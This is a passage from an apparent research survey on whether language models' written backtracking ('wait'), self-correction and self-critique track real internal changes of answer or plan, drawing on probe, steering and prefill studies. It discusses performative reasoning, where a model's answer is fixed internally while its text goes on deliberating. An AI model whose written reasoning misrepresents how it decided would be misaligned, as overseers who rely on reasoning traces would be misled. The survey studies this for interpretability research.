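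The closest thing to a model revising an encoded answer unprompted comes from a very small experiment. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is the right answer because the car must be there too, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. It recommended driving in 10, nine of them after extended reasoning. Jo examined six of these 10 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the model committed to driving, the oracle answered *walk* in five of the six, although it usually answered *drive* on unrelated text.

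Jo suggests that walking is the model's default, which reasoning occasionally overrides late. That would be a case of reasoning revising a latent plan, but the timing is odd. If reasoning had already changed the decision, the state just before the answer should have favoured driving. Either the model switched within a token or two, or the oracle was reading something other than the decision, such as the arguments for walking that the model had just considered.

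## Does backtracking mark a real change inside the model?

A reasoning model may write several lines of algebra, add "Wait, that can't be right", and try another method. If it was heading for one answer before the "wait" and a different one after, something inside it has changed. But models learn to write "wait" from training examples and rewards, so a model could learn to write it without changing which answer it is heading for.

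Even where *wait* and a change of answer occur together, the reason is unclear. Writing the word may cause the change by leading the model to look for a mistake. The model may instead write *wait* because its answer has already changed. Or a hard question may cause both, without either affecting the other. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to measure the model's answer at each step without relying on what the model has written about it.

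### Three ways to read an unfinished answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compiled such a record for two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning.

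The researchers tried to predict the model's final answer from each point in its reasoning in three ways. They trained probes on the model's activations. They cut the reasoning off and forced the model to answer immediately. They also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and identify which answer, if any, the first model had settled on.

Probes that read a single token predicted R1's MMLU answers with 32% accuracy, little better than guessing. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far, reached 88%. The same kind of probe trained on random labels got 28%, so the attention probes weren't computing the answers themselves. The answer seems to be encoded only at certain tokens. The dip that single-token probes showed partway through reasoning about tool calls may therefore have occurred because they were reading tokens that didn't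 encode the answer.

On MMLU, the probes and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the text monitor caught up later. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

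To measure the difference, they compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the course of the reasoning. A gap near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as it became readable inside the model:

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
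| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is much smaller for GPT-OSS. Its less accurate probe may partly explain this. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where they predicted 51% of GPT-OSS's answers and 68% of R1's. But forced answering, which uses no probe, gives a similar result. GPT-OSS also wrote fewer steps, which makes the slopes harder to estimate.

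The size of the MMLU gap also depends on the monitor, which was instructed to give no answer rather than guess too early. A monitor that guessed sooner would have closed some of the gap, but it couldn't have closed all of it on questions like the one about the New World Order, because the probe's confidence was already high before there was any reasoning to read.

### Do confident models hesitate less?

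If R1 often wrote *wait* while its answer was already settled, its hesitations would be part of the performance. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark three kinds of step, which they call inflection points. In a backtrack, the model corrects earlier reasoning. In a realisation, a new insight changes its direction, and in a reconsideration, it questions what it has written. They then picked out the MMLU responses in which the probe started with at least 90% confidence in one answer and never fell below that. There were 215 of these among 522 responses from R1, and 124 among 514 from GPT-OSS. These are the numbers of inflection points per 100 steps:

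| Type of step | R1, confident throughout | R1, other responses | GPT-OSS, confident throughout | GPT-OSS, other responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Realisation | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Backtrack | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| All | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Inflection points are roughly twice as frequent in the less confident responses, which is a weaker pattern than the paper's abstract describes. According to the abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts of belief. R1's overall rate was 3.8 inflection points per 100 steps, which implies that about 15% of them came in responses where the probe's reading stayed steady throughout.

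The less confident group is also very broad. It includes any response in which the probe's confidence was below 90% at some point, even if it started at 80% and climbed steadily without the probe ever favouring another answer. The table therefore links hesitation to lower confidence but not to a change of answer.

### Does the answer move before or after *wait*?

R1's responses may contain more hesitations on hard questions, and its preferred answer may also change more often on them. Responses with many hesitations would then contain many changes of answer even if the hesitations didn't cause the changes. The answer might change in the fifth paragraph, for example, and the *wait* come in the fortieth. Comparing whole responses can't rule this out, so the researchers also looked at individual steps.

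A shift here means a 20% change in the probability of the probe's leading answer from one step to the next. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider (an inflection point) within ten steps after a shift as in stretches without one. This fits the idea that its text reflects a change that has already happened. But the pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, where the reasoning had looked most genuine. An inflection point made a later shift hardly any more likely on either set.

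The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret. The main text describes inflection points as coming before shifts on both sets, as they would if writing *wait* caused the change. But the appendix shows that on MMLU, reconsiderations also tended to follow shifts, occurring after 59% of shifts but only 35% of stretches without one. On GPQA-Diamond, inflection points were less likely after a shift. The results depended substantially on the length of the window and the threshold for a shift, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that they found no consistent order.

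Single cases can still be clear. When R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, it at first favoured option B, which would be right in Python 2. The probe's confidence in B rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At the 38th step, R1's reasoning turned to how the two versions differ, and its text and the probe's prediction both changed to another answer at about the same time. An encoded answer did change during the reasoning. But this doesn't show that R1 had detected its leaning towards B, because the fact about Python 3 would have counted against B either way.

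The same word can also play different roles within one response. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cut off a model's reasoning at successive points and measured the probability of the correct answer, which often jumped. A *wait* before the jump tended to open another attempt at the problem, as in "Wait, but actually". When a *wait* came after the jump, the model was usually rechecking an answer it had already reached. Averaging over both kinds could hide a consistent order in either.

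Hwang and colleagues also compared two 32-billion-parameter models trained on R1's written reasoning, one on about 800,000 examples and the other on about 1,000. Both were more likely to write *wait* in responses that ended in a wrong answer, but in the model with less training, such words lined up less closely with jumps in the answer's probability. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model can learn when to write *wait* from a few examples without fully acquiring the shifts in probability that usually accompany it.

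### What happens just before *wait*

Steering experiments can show whether something inside the model causes backtracking. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark the sentences in which distilled versions of R1 abandoned one approach for another. They derived a steering direction from the activations at those sentences and at the token just before each. Adding this direction made the models backtrack more on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

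Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked at earlier activations in one of these models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Their direction was best at inducing backtracking when they took it from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. So the model's activations contain something that can promote backtracking before its text shows any sign of it. This could be part of a latent plan to backtrack, but only if it also shapes the rest of the sentence before the *wait*, which the experiment didn't test.

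Ward and colleagues then gave the same text to Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek had made the distilled one. The direction they obtained from the base model was similar to the distilled model's, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical. It induced backtracking in the distilled model about as effectively as that model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Reasoning training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

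We don't yet know what the signal represents. The direction from the base model doesn't directly raise the probability of *wait* or *but*, so it probably represents something more abstract. The base model computed the signal while reading text another model wrote, which suggests that the signal responds to something in the text, such as a step that doesn't follow. The signal could still carry information about a plan, because the two models are closely related and the base model may form plans similar to the other model's when it reads the same words.

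The signal is also only part of the mechanism. Ward and colleagues found it active across much of the text, including where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write *wait* more often, though less than steering with their direction did, so a steered model that writes *wait* may only be reacting to a general disturbance in its activations.

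Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the token immediately before *wait* in the same distilled model. Of 32,768 features, they selected the 50 that most increased the probability of *wait* and the 50 that most reduced it. Many of the features that reduced it also affected the reasoning. Adding one made the model go back to its initial approach, and adding another made it write repeatedly that it didn't know. So just before a *wait*, the model may be close to several continuations, some of which would also change the direction of its reasoning.

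### Does backtracking on demand improve the answers?

A model that backtracks more under steering may be reconsidering more, or it may only be writing words like *wait* and *hmm* more often. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting these words, then used GPT-4o to check the measure. GPT-4o classified 63% of the keyword sentences as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the two strongest steering settings. It applied a stricter standard than the researchers, who accepted about 83% of keyword sentences as genuine. But the drop suggests that strong steering added many *waits* after which the model didn't change its approach.

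Troitskii and colleagues tested a model on 100 mathematical problems, steering it with one feature at a time for the first 100 tokens. Without steering, the model solved 81. With a feature that promotes *wait*, it solved 61 and typically wrote 45% more. With each of three features that suppress *wait*, it solved between 79 and 84 and wrote 21% to 39% more.

In the researchers' example, the model had to find three prime numbers that add up to 100. Adding the *wait*-promoting feature made it break off to recall unrelated things, such as a new study about the US government. The feature evidently does more than make the model reconsider, so the lost accuracy may have come from these digressions rather than from reconsidering.

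*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that preventing models from generating *wait*, *hmm*, *alternatively* and similar tokens shortened their reasoning while keeping performance acceptable. Useful reconsideration doesn't seem to depend on these words, and a model can still check its work without them.

Telling a model to reconsider can improve its accuracy. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning, then queried the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a second time with an added line that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% on mathematical problems, by less than half a percentage point on cryptic crosswords, and hardly at all on sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved.

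In mathematics, the second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro take this as evidence against random flipping. But the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, and 23% of each group changed to the other. The model may also have replaced many wrong answers with other wrong ones, which these figures don't count. So the second attempt was better on average, but the figures don't show that the model could tell which answers needed changing. The extra query also gave it another chance to work on the problem. Replacing the instruction to reconsider with a neutral line of the same length would help show how much the instruction contributed.

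### How often reflection changes the answer

Models rarely change an answer they have already written when they reconsider it unprompted. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) analysed 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematical problems. The study used a language model to find every place where the reasoning reached a possible final answer, and treated the text between two such places as a reflection. Human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of the answers the language model found.

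More than 90% of reflections repeated the model's earlier answer or, if that answer was right, gave an equivalent one. Usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

A low rate of correction isn't necessarily a fault, since a good check should confirm a first answer that is right. More surprisingly, training on reflections improved models' first answers much more than their ability to correct them. Kang and colleagues trained two models on responses that continued to the sixth candidate answer, and compared them with models trained on responses that stopped at the first. The additional reflections raised accuracy by about four points, of which only 0.3 came from correcting first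 answers.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for changes of strategy at any point in the reasoning, in more than a million responses. GPT-4o found one in 6.3% of them. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, responses with a change of strategy were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. This looks like strong evidence that changing course does harm, but most of the difference comes from combining unlike tasks. More than four fifths of the changes occurred on the sliding-block puzzles, where the model was almost always wrong with or without one.

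The mathematical problems alone give a fairer comparison. On these, 14% of responses with a change of strategy were right, compared with 33% of the others. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem and controlled for how randomly tokens were sampled, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to 8. On crosswords, responses with a change of strategy did better, but after the same adjustments that difference could be due to chance. The remaining gap in mathematics doesn't show that changing strategy hurts, because models may be more likely to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly.

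These results may not hold for the strongest reasoning models. The paper gives two incompatible rates for DeepSeek-R1, at most 0.25% and about 5%.

Both studies also leave out most of what matters for latent plans. Kang and colleagues start counting once the model has written an answer, so they find only corrections to visible text. If a model first leans towards 15 but works out 12 before writing either, their method records 12 as its first answer and no correction. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's method includes the text before the first answer, but it detects changes of strategy from the wording. It would miss a change the model didn't put into words, and it may count some hesitations that changed nothing.

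### Signals that a model could use to reconsider

A model could choose when to backtrack much better if it had some internal sign that its answer was wrong. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the answers a model reaches during its reasoning are correct. The probes were highly accurate, and could often predict correctness before the model had finished formulating an answer. Using a probe to decide when to stop reduced the number of tokens the model wrote by 24%, with no loss of performance.

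Zhang and colleagues conclude that models encode whether their answers are right but fail to exploit this information. Researchers can read it with a probe, but the needless tokens suggest that the model uses it poorly when deciding when to stop. The signal may still influence backtracking. To find out, researchers would need to change it during the reasoning and see whether the model backtracks more or less often.

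*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that another hidden state does influence backtracking. Reasoning models answered each question 64 times without reasoning, then answered it with their normal reasoning. When the immediate guesses were further from the answer the model eventually reached, the reasoning was 21% to 43% longer in the main results and contained more words such as *wait*. Question difficulty alone doesn't easily explain this, because the models took about equally long to reach a first answer while reasoning, whether their guesses had been close or far.

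Dang and colleagues tested whether a model's guess affects how long it reasons by training a 14-billion-parameter distilled model to change its guesses. The questions asked how often a letter occurs in a word. Where the model's guesses had been close to its final answers, they trained it on false statements about the answer. Its reasoning then averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on false statements about other questions. Where the guesses had been far off, training on the correct answer shortened the reasoning to 412 tokens, compared with 601 after training on correct statements about other questions.

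This is close to the test that distinguishes detecting a plan from reading the text, because the question stayed the same while the model's unspoken guess changed. But the training altered the model's parameters, not just one state, and may also have disturbed its later reasoning. Accuracy fell from 90% to 83% when the model learned the false answers.

The model seems to pick up the guess again by attending to the question. It attended to the question more than four times as strongly when writing words such as *wait* as it did elsewhere, and a separate probe showed that activations at the question carried information about the guess. Deleting the question as soon as the model had reached an answer shortened the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53%, while accuracy dropped only slightly or, in some cases, improved. But the deletion also stopped the model from checking its work against the question,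 so the guess may not account for the whole reduction.

In these cases, the early guess interfered with the reasoned answer. Before reasoning about how many times the letter *r* occurs in *strawberry*, DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards two. It then spelled the word out, correctly counted three, and wrote that it might be making a mistake. Its reasoning had overridden the guess but not erased it, and the model wrote *wait* when the guess resurfaced.

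## Does self-monitoring or self-critique catch the plan, or only what has been written?

Suppose a user asks a model how to fold a fitted sheet, and the model starts explaining how volcanoes erupt. It then writes "Wait, that's not right" and explains how to fold the sheet. The model may have detected an internal state that was pushing it towards volcanoes, or it may have read what it had written and noticed that it was off topic. Similarly, when a user asks a model to criticise a finished answer, the criticism could draw on the internal state that produced the answer or only on the text.

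### Restarting while researchers steer the model off topic

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) created this situation deliberately. They gave five models 38 everyday requests, such as how to add fractions or make an omelette, and steered each answer towards an unrelated topic at every token. The steering features had concrete meanings and were not among the 100 most active in the model's normal answer. They set each feature's strength so that the model's first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100.

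Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, looked for phrases such as "let me try again", treated the text after each one as a new attempt, and scored every attempt for how well it answered the request. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its 4,877 responses and improved its answer in about half of those, or 3.8% of all responses. A smaller Llama model and three Gemma 2 models restarted successfully in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 responses. McKenzie and colleagues call this recovery endogenous steering resistance, because it comes from the model itself while the steering continues.

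In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature for positions of the human body. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, which scored 0. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation of probability that scored 75. This explanation still included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends, so the model had only partly overcome the steering.

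Successful restarts were most common when the steering was strong enough to send the answer off topic but not so strong that the model repeated itself. How the researchers built the steering direction made little difference. When they used directions derived from random Wikipedia articles instead of features, 3.6% of 278 responses contained a successful restart.

The scoring counted only restarts that the model announced. McKenzie and colleagues also had a judge look for silent recoveries, but it sometimes gave high scores to answers that had never gone off topic, so they didn't rely on its results. The model's true recovery rate may be higher than 3.8%.

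### The off-topic text is enough to cause a restart

To separate the effect of the text from that of the steering, the researchers prefilled an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B with the openings of off-topic answers that the model had written while steered, then let the copy continue. If restarts depended on detecting the steering, the copy should rarely have restarted.

| Condition | Responses | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
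|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, 500 characters supplied | 200 | 7.0% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,100 characters supplied | 192 | 13.5% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,500 characters supplied | 177 | 11.3% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, 2,000 characters supplied | 109 | 11.9% | About 95% |
| Steered throughout, nothing supplied | – | 2–3% | About 50% |

The unsteered copy restarted more often than the steered model and recovered much more reliably, so a model can notice that its answer has gone off topic without detecting any steering. When the copy reads about standing and sitting, it presumably forms its own representation of body positions, and it may respond to that. But that representation comes from the text, so the copy would still be responding to what has been written.

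How much more often the unsteered copy restarted depends on which requests are counted. The steered model's 2–3% rate covers only requests on which it stayed off topic long enough to supply the openings, so it excludes those on which it restarted early. Across all requests, the steered model restarted in 7.4% of responses, which is within the unsteered copy's range. The difference in success remains, because only about half of the steered model's restarts succeeded whichever requests are counted, so continuous steering evidently makes recovery harder.

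The comparison shows only a net effect, so it can't rule out that detecting the steering sometimes helped the model restart. But detection isn't needed to explain the restarts.

### What keeps the model on topic afterwards

After noticing the wrong topic, the model must still write a better answer while the steering continues. Once it has written a sentence or two about probability, that text may help it stay on the subject, since language models tend to continue what is already written.

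The researchers measured how much of the recovery on-topic text alone explains, using 447 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B had recovered. They compared the text after each natural correction with what the steered model wrote when they supplied an on-topic opening of matched length. The steered model's text scored 8.7 on average with no opening, 30.4 with the on-topic opening, and 54.5 after a natural correction. On-topic text alone therefore accounts for just under half of the improvement seen after a natural correction.

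*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* concludes in its lay summary that the model's reading of its own off-topic text often triggers the restart, but that ordinary text continuation can't fully explain why it then stays on topic. A process inside the model could be resisting the steering, though the text could also explain more of the recovery than the paper's control allows for. After a natural correction, the model can read both the off-topic passage and the sentence rejecting it. "Wait, I made a mistake!" after a paragraph about sitting and standing is a clear cue to avoid those subjects, and the opening supplied in the control contains no such cue. Researchers could test this by giving a fresh steered copy of the model all the visible text, including the mistake and the correction. If the copy stayed on topic equally well, reading that text would be enough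 to explain why the original did.

The choice of episodes may also exaggerate the difference. McKenzie and colleagues count a restart as resistance only if it improves the answer. If they chose the 447 episodes by that definition, the average of 54.5 excludes failed restarts, whereas the average of 30.4 includes both good and bad continuations. If an equal number of restarts failed and scored 8.7, the same as text with no opening, the average for all restarts would be about 32, barely above the 30.4 with the supplied opening.

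### Features that contribute to restarts

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that might be involved in noticing the wrong topic. They shuffled unsteered answers to the 38 requests, so that instructions for an omelette might follow a question about changing a bicycle tyre. They selected 26 features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs.

Setting these features to zero during steering reduced restarts by a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts scored about the same as before. Removing 26 random features with similar activity didn't reduce restarts, so the effect wasn't simply a result of damaging the model, and at least some of the selected features help cause restarts.

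The selection method suggests that these features respond to text. The model wrote the answers without being steered, and the mismatched pairs were wrong only in that the answer didn't fit the request. In 146 recoveries, the features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passage as in ordinary answers, and their activity began to fall before the correction appeared. The researchers regard this as consistent with internal monitoring, but a mechanism that monitors the written answer would produce the same pattern.

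Some of the features may not detect anything, since only about half were clearly more active on mismatched answers. Others have labels about realising a mistake or about an assistant that needs to correct something. Removing these could make the model less likely to write a correction even when it has detected the problem.

In a further test on 20 new requests, removing only the features that had been more active on mismatched answers reduced successful restarts. Removing only the other features also reduced them, which the researchers hadn't predicted. Each condition had about 240 responses and only 7 to 12 successful restarts, too few to show which features matter most. McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a circuit for detecting off-topic content.

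### Telling or training a model to watch itself

Telling the models to stop and get back on track if they noticed themselves going off topic had a much larger effect than removing the features. Restarts by Llama-3.3-70B rose from 7.4% of responses to 31.7%, and successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. The share of restarts that succeeded stayed at about half, so the instruction made the model interrupt itself more often but didn't make it better at recovering.

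The model could follow this instruction, which told it to stop, just by rereading what it had written. Other instructions warned the model that something was distracting it, and some named the topic. These helped less, but the comparison favours the instruction to stop because the scoring counted only explicit restarts. A model that followed "Ignore it" perfectly would stay on topic from the beginning and have nothing to restart.

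Training produced a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote examples in which an answer begins on the wrong subject, admits the mistake and then answers properly. McKenzie and colleagues trained the model only on the admission and the proper answer, so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. As they increased the proportion of these examples in the training data, the model restarted its answer more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer didn't rise.

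The researchers offer several explanations. The model may have learned the wording of self-correction without learning to monitor itself, or continuous steering may limit recovery even if it monitors itself well. The training examples also taught it to react to mistakes already in the text, but gave it no chance to detect a state that hadn't yet affected the text.

### An imposed topic is not the model's own plan

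In these experiments, the researchers implanted a disturbance, so the model hadn't formed a plan to discuss body positions. They deliberately chose topics unrelated to the request, which produced text that any reader would find odd.

A plan that a model forms itself usually fits the request. If the model plans to end a line with *rabbit*, or to call a search tool it doesn't need, everything it writes before that point may look appropriate. A mechanism that compares the answer with the question would then find no mismatch. So even a model that always recovered from steering towards irrelevant topics could be unable to detect its own plans.

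McKenzie and colleagues also caution that they tested only five models from two families, so they can't tell whether the largest one recovered because of its size, design or training. They could examine features in only one layer of that model. They also chose which layer to steer partly because it gave clearer recoveries, so the effect may look more common than it would at other layers. Whether a model can report an injected concept when asked, before writing about it, is a separate question.

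### Asking a model to check its answer

Users can ask a model to review its answer and try again, without waiting for it to interrupt itself. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having models answer a question, criticise their answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

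Earlier studies had reported gains because the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the same multiple-choice questions. On a writing task, another reported gain came from a critique prompt that explained the task better than the original prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the better explanation in the original prompt, first attempts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. In both cases, the revision drew on information beyond the draft, but that information came from the researchers, not from the model's plan.

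Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their reasoning was right. They suggest that asking for a critique acts as an additional prompt and can push the model away from a good answer. On the common-sense questions, asking GPT-3.5 to look for problems may have led it to switch to another plausible option, regardless of why it had chosen the first.

Newer models do better, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found with five models. The gains were largest on SAT problems, where the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on these problems. The table compares them with multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and gives each change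 as a share of all questions:

| Model | SAT, wrong to right | SAT, right to wrong | BBEH, wrong to right | BBEH, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% |

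A model can check a SAT solution using only the formula and the proposed values, both of which are in the text, without knowing how it arrived at those values. On the BBEH questions, where an answer may be harder to check, Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 spoiled slightly more answers than they repaired. One would expect this pattern if the critique worked from the draft alone. Some of the gains may also come just from trying a second time.

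In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell. Since it replaced nearly every clue, it can't have been using its critique to decide which clues needed replacing.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that all of them were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for how convincing each model's errors were. If a critique had useful access to the state behind an answer, a model might instead be better at finding its own errors than another model's. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions to difficult mathematical problems than in other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did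 worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may just have been hard to spot.

A model that is worse at catching its own errors than errors from other sources may still have access to its earlier states. The gap in knowledge that caused a mistake can also keep the model from recognising it, and this could outweigh any benefit from access. A fairer test would use errors that the model can recognise.

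### Missing an error in its own turn

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separates failing to recognise an error from failing to correct it. He gave models the same error in two places. In one version, the user asked for 1 + 1 and added that the answer was 3. In the other, the user only asked the question, and Tsui prefilled the model's turn with "The answer is 3". In his example, the model corrected the user's error but not the one prefilled in its own turn.

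Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

For example, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer to simple questions 90.6% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 46.2% when it was in the model's turn. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy when the error appeared to be its own, was therefore 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 49%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that developers hadn't trained to reason at length, though this isn't the share of errors they missed.

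Llama-3.3-70B, the model that sometimes restarted under steering, had blind spots of 32% to 69% on Tsui's three sets of problems. Still, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), models without special reasoning training can recover from errors that researchers insert into their reasoning, sometimes without announcing the correction.

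Tsui compared the models' activations at the last token of the error when it was in the user's turn and when it was in the model's own turn. He averaged the differences to get a direction representing whose turn the text was in. He then placed the error in the model's turn and, at that token only, steered the activations towards their user-turn state. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B generally corrected more errors as the steering grew stronger, up to a point. When it was very strong, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new turn before correcting the error, as though a user had sent it the text.

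Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. It hardly moved the activations along the direction that represents whose turn it is, so most of its effect must come from something else. Part of the effect may come from making the model continue where it would have ended its turn. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which Tsui attributes to training data full of corrections. When he trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

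McKenzie and colleagues trained the same model to correct itself, and it tried to do so more often but succeeded at no higher a rate. Both the training examples and the test differed from Tsui's. Tsui's model had to overcome an error in the text, whereas theirs had to recover while the steering continued to push it off topic.

The blind spot shows that a model may be able to detect an error and still not correct it, so a model that fails to correct a plan may still have access to that plan. But Tsui's main experiments can't show whether a model has access to its plans, because he supplied the errors. The model had never planned to answer 3, and the text contained everything it needed to detect the mistake.

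He also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models evidently had the knowledge to catch those, but they may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The much larger figure for inserted errors therefore does not estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes when they could have recognised them.

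### Revising a draft without finding its fault

A request for revision can work even if the model doesn't identify what is wrong. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, had six small models complete sentences that tended to lead to abusive text, then asked for a respectful, non-toxic revision. They compared the model's activations while it wrote the two versions:

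shift = average activations in the revision − average activations in the first version

The average covers all the tokens in each version. Lee and colleagues then built a separate steering direction from examples of toxic and non-toxic text. The shift partly aligned with this direction, and did so more closely than when they asked only for a more concise revision. The shift had almost no similarity to random directions.

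Some similarity is unsurprising, since activations depend on words and the first version contained more toxic words than the second. The researchers found stronger evidence when they averaged the shift over 200 other prompts and added it to the activations while a model read a new prompt, with no draft and no request to revise. At the best layer and strength, this made the completions less toxic than the request for revision had, in all six models.

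The averaged shift can't contain information about a particular draft's faults, because there was no draft. It pushes the model towards inoffensive text in general. If a request for revision works the same way, the model can improve its answer without detecting a fault in the text or the plan behind it. The experiment shows that such a push is enough to change the output, though the request may also do other things.

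The same method also works in reverse. When asked to make harmless completions toxic, Qwen2.5-7B raised their average toxicity from 0.017 to 0.778 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model followed this instruction just as it did the one to remove abuse, even though nothing was wrong with the drafts.

*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) had already proposed that moral self-correction is superficial, meaning that models follow the instruction without recognising problems in their output or changing their internal states accordingly. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this view and suggests that the models' training data may have included similar exchanges. Lee and colleagues did find a change in internal states, which conflicts with that part of the account. But that change doesn't require the model to recognise a problem, and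 an instruction to be respectful would probably produce much the same change if someone else had written the draft.

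## Can a model tell what it intended before it wrote?

A person who blurts out an odd word can usually say whether she meant it. She needs to know her intention to answer, but she doesn't need to change it. Researchers can ask a language model the same question by inserting a word into its response and then asking whether it meant to say that word. The model's answer could depend on whether the word fits the conversation, which any reader could judge from the text. It could also depend on what the model computed before the word appeared, which would be a way of detecting a plan.

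### A word the model never chose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could tell if they had intended a word in their own output. He showed a model a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and asked which word came to mind. He prefilled the model's answer with a random word, such as *bread*, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically answered that it was an accident.

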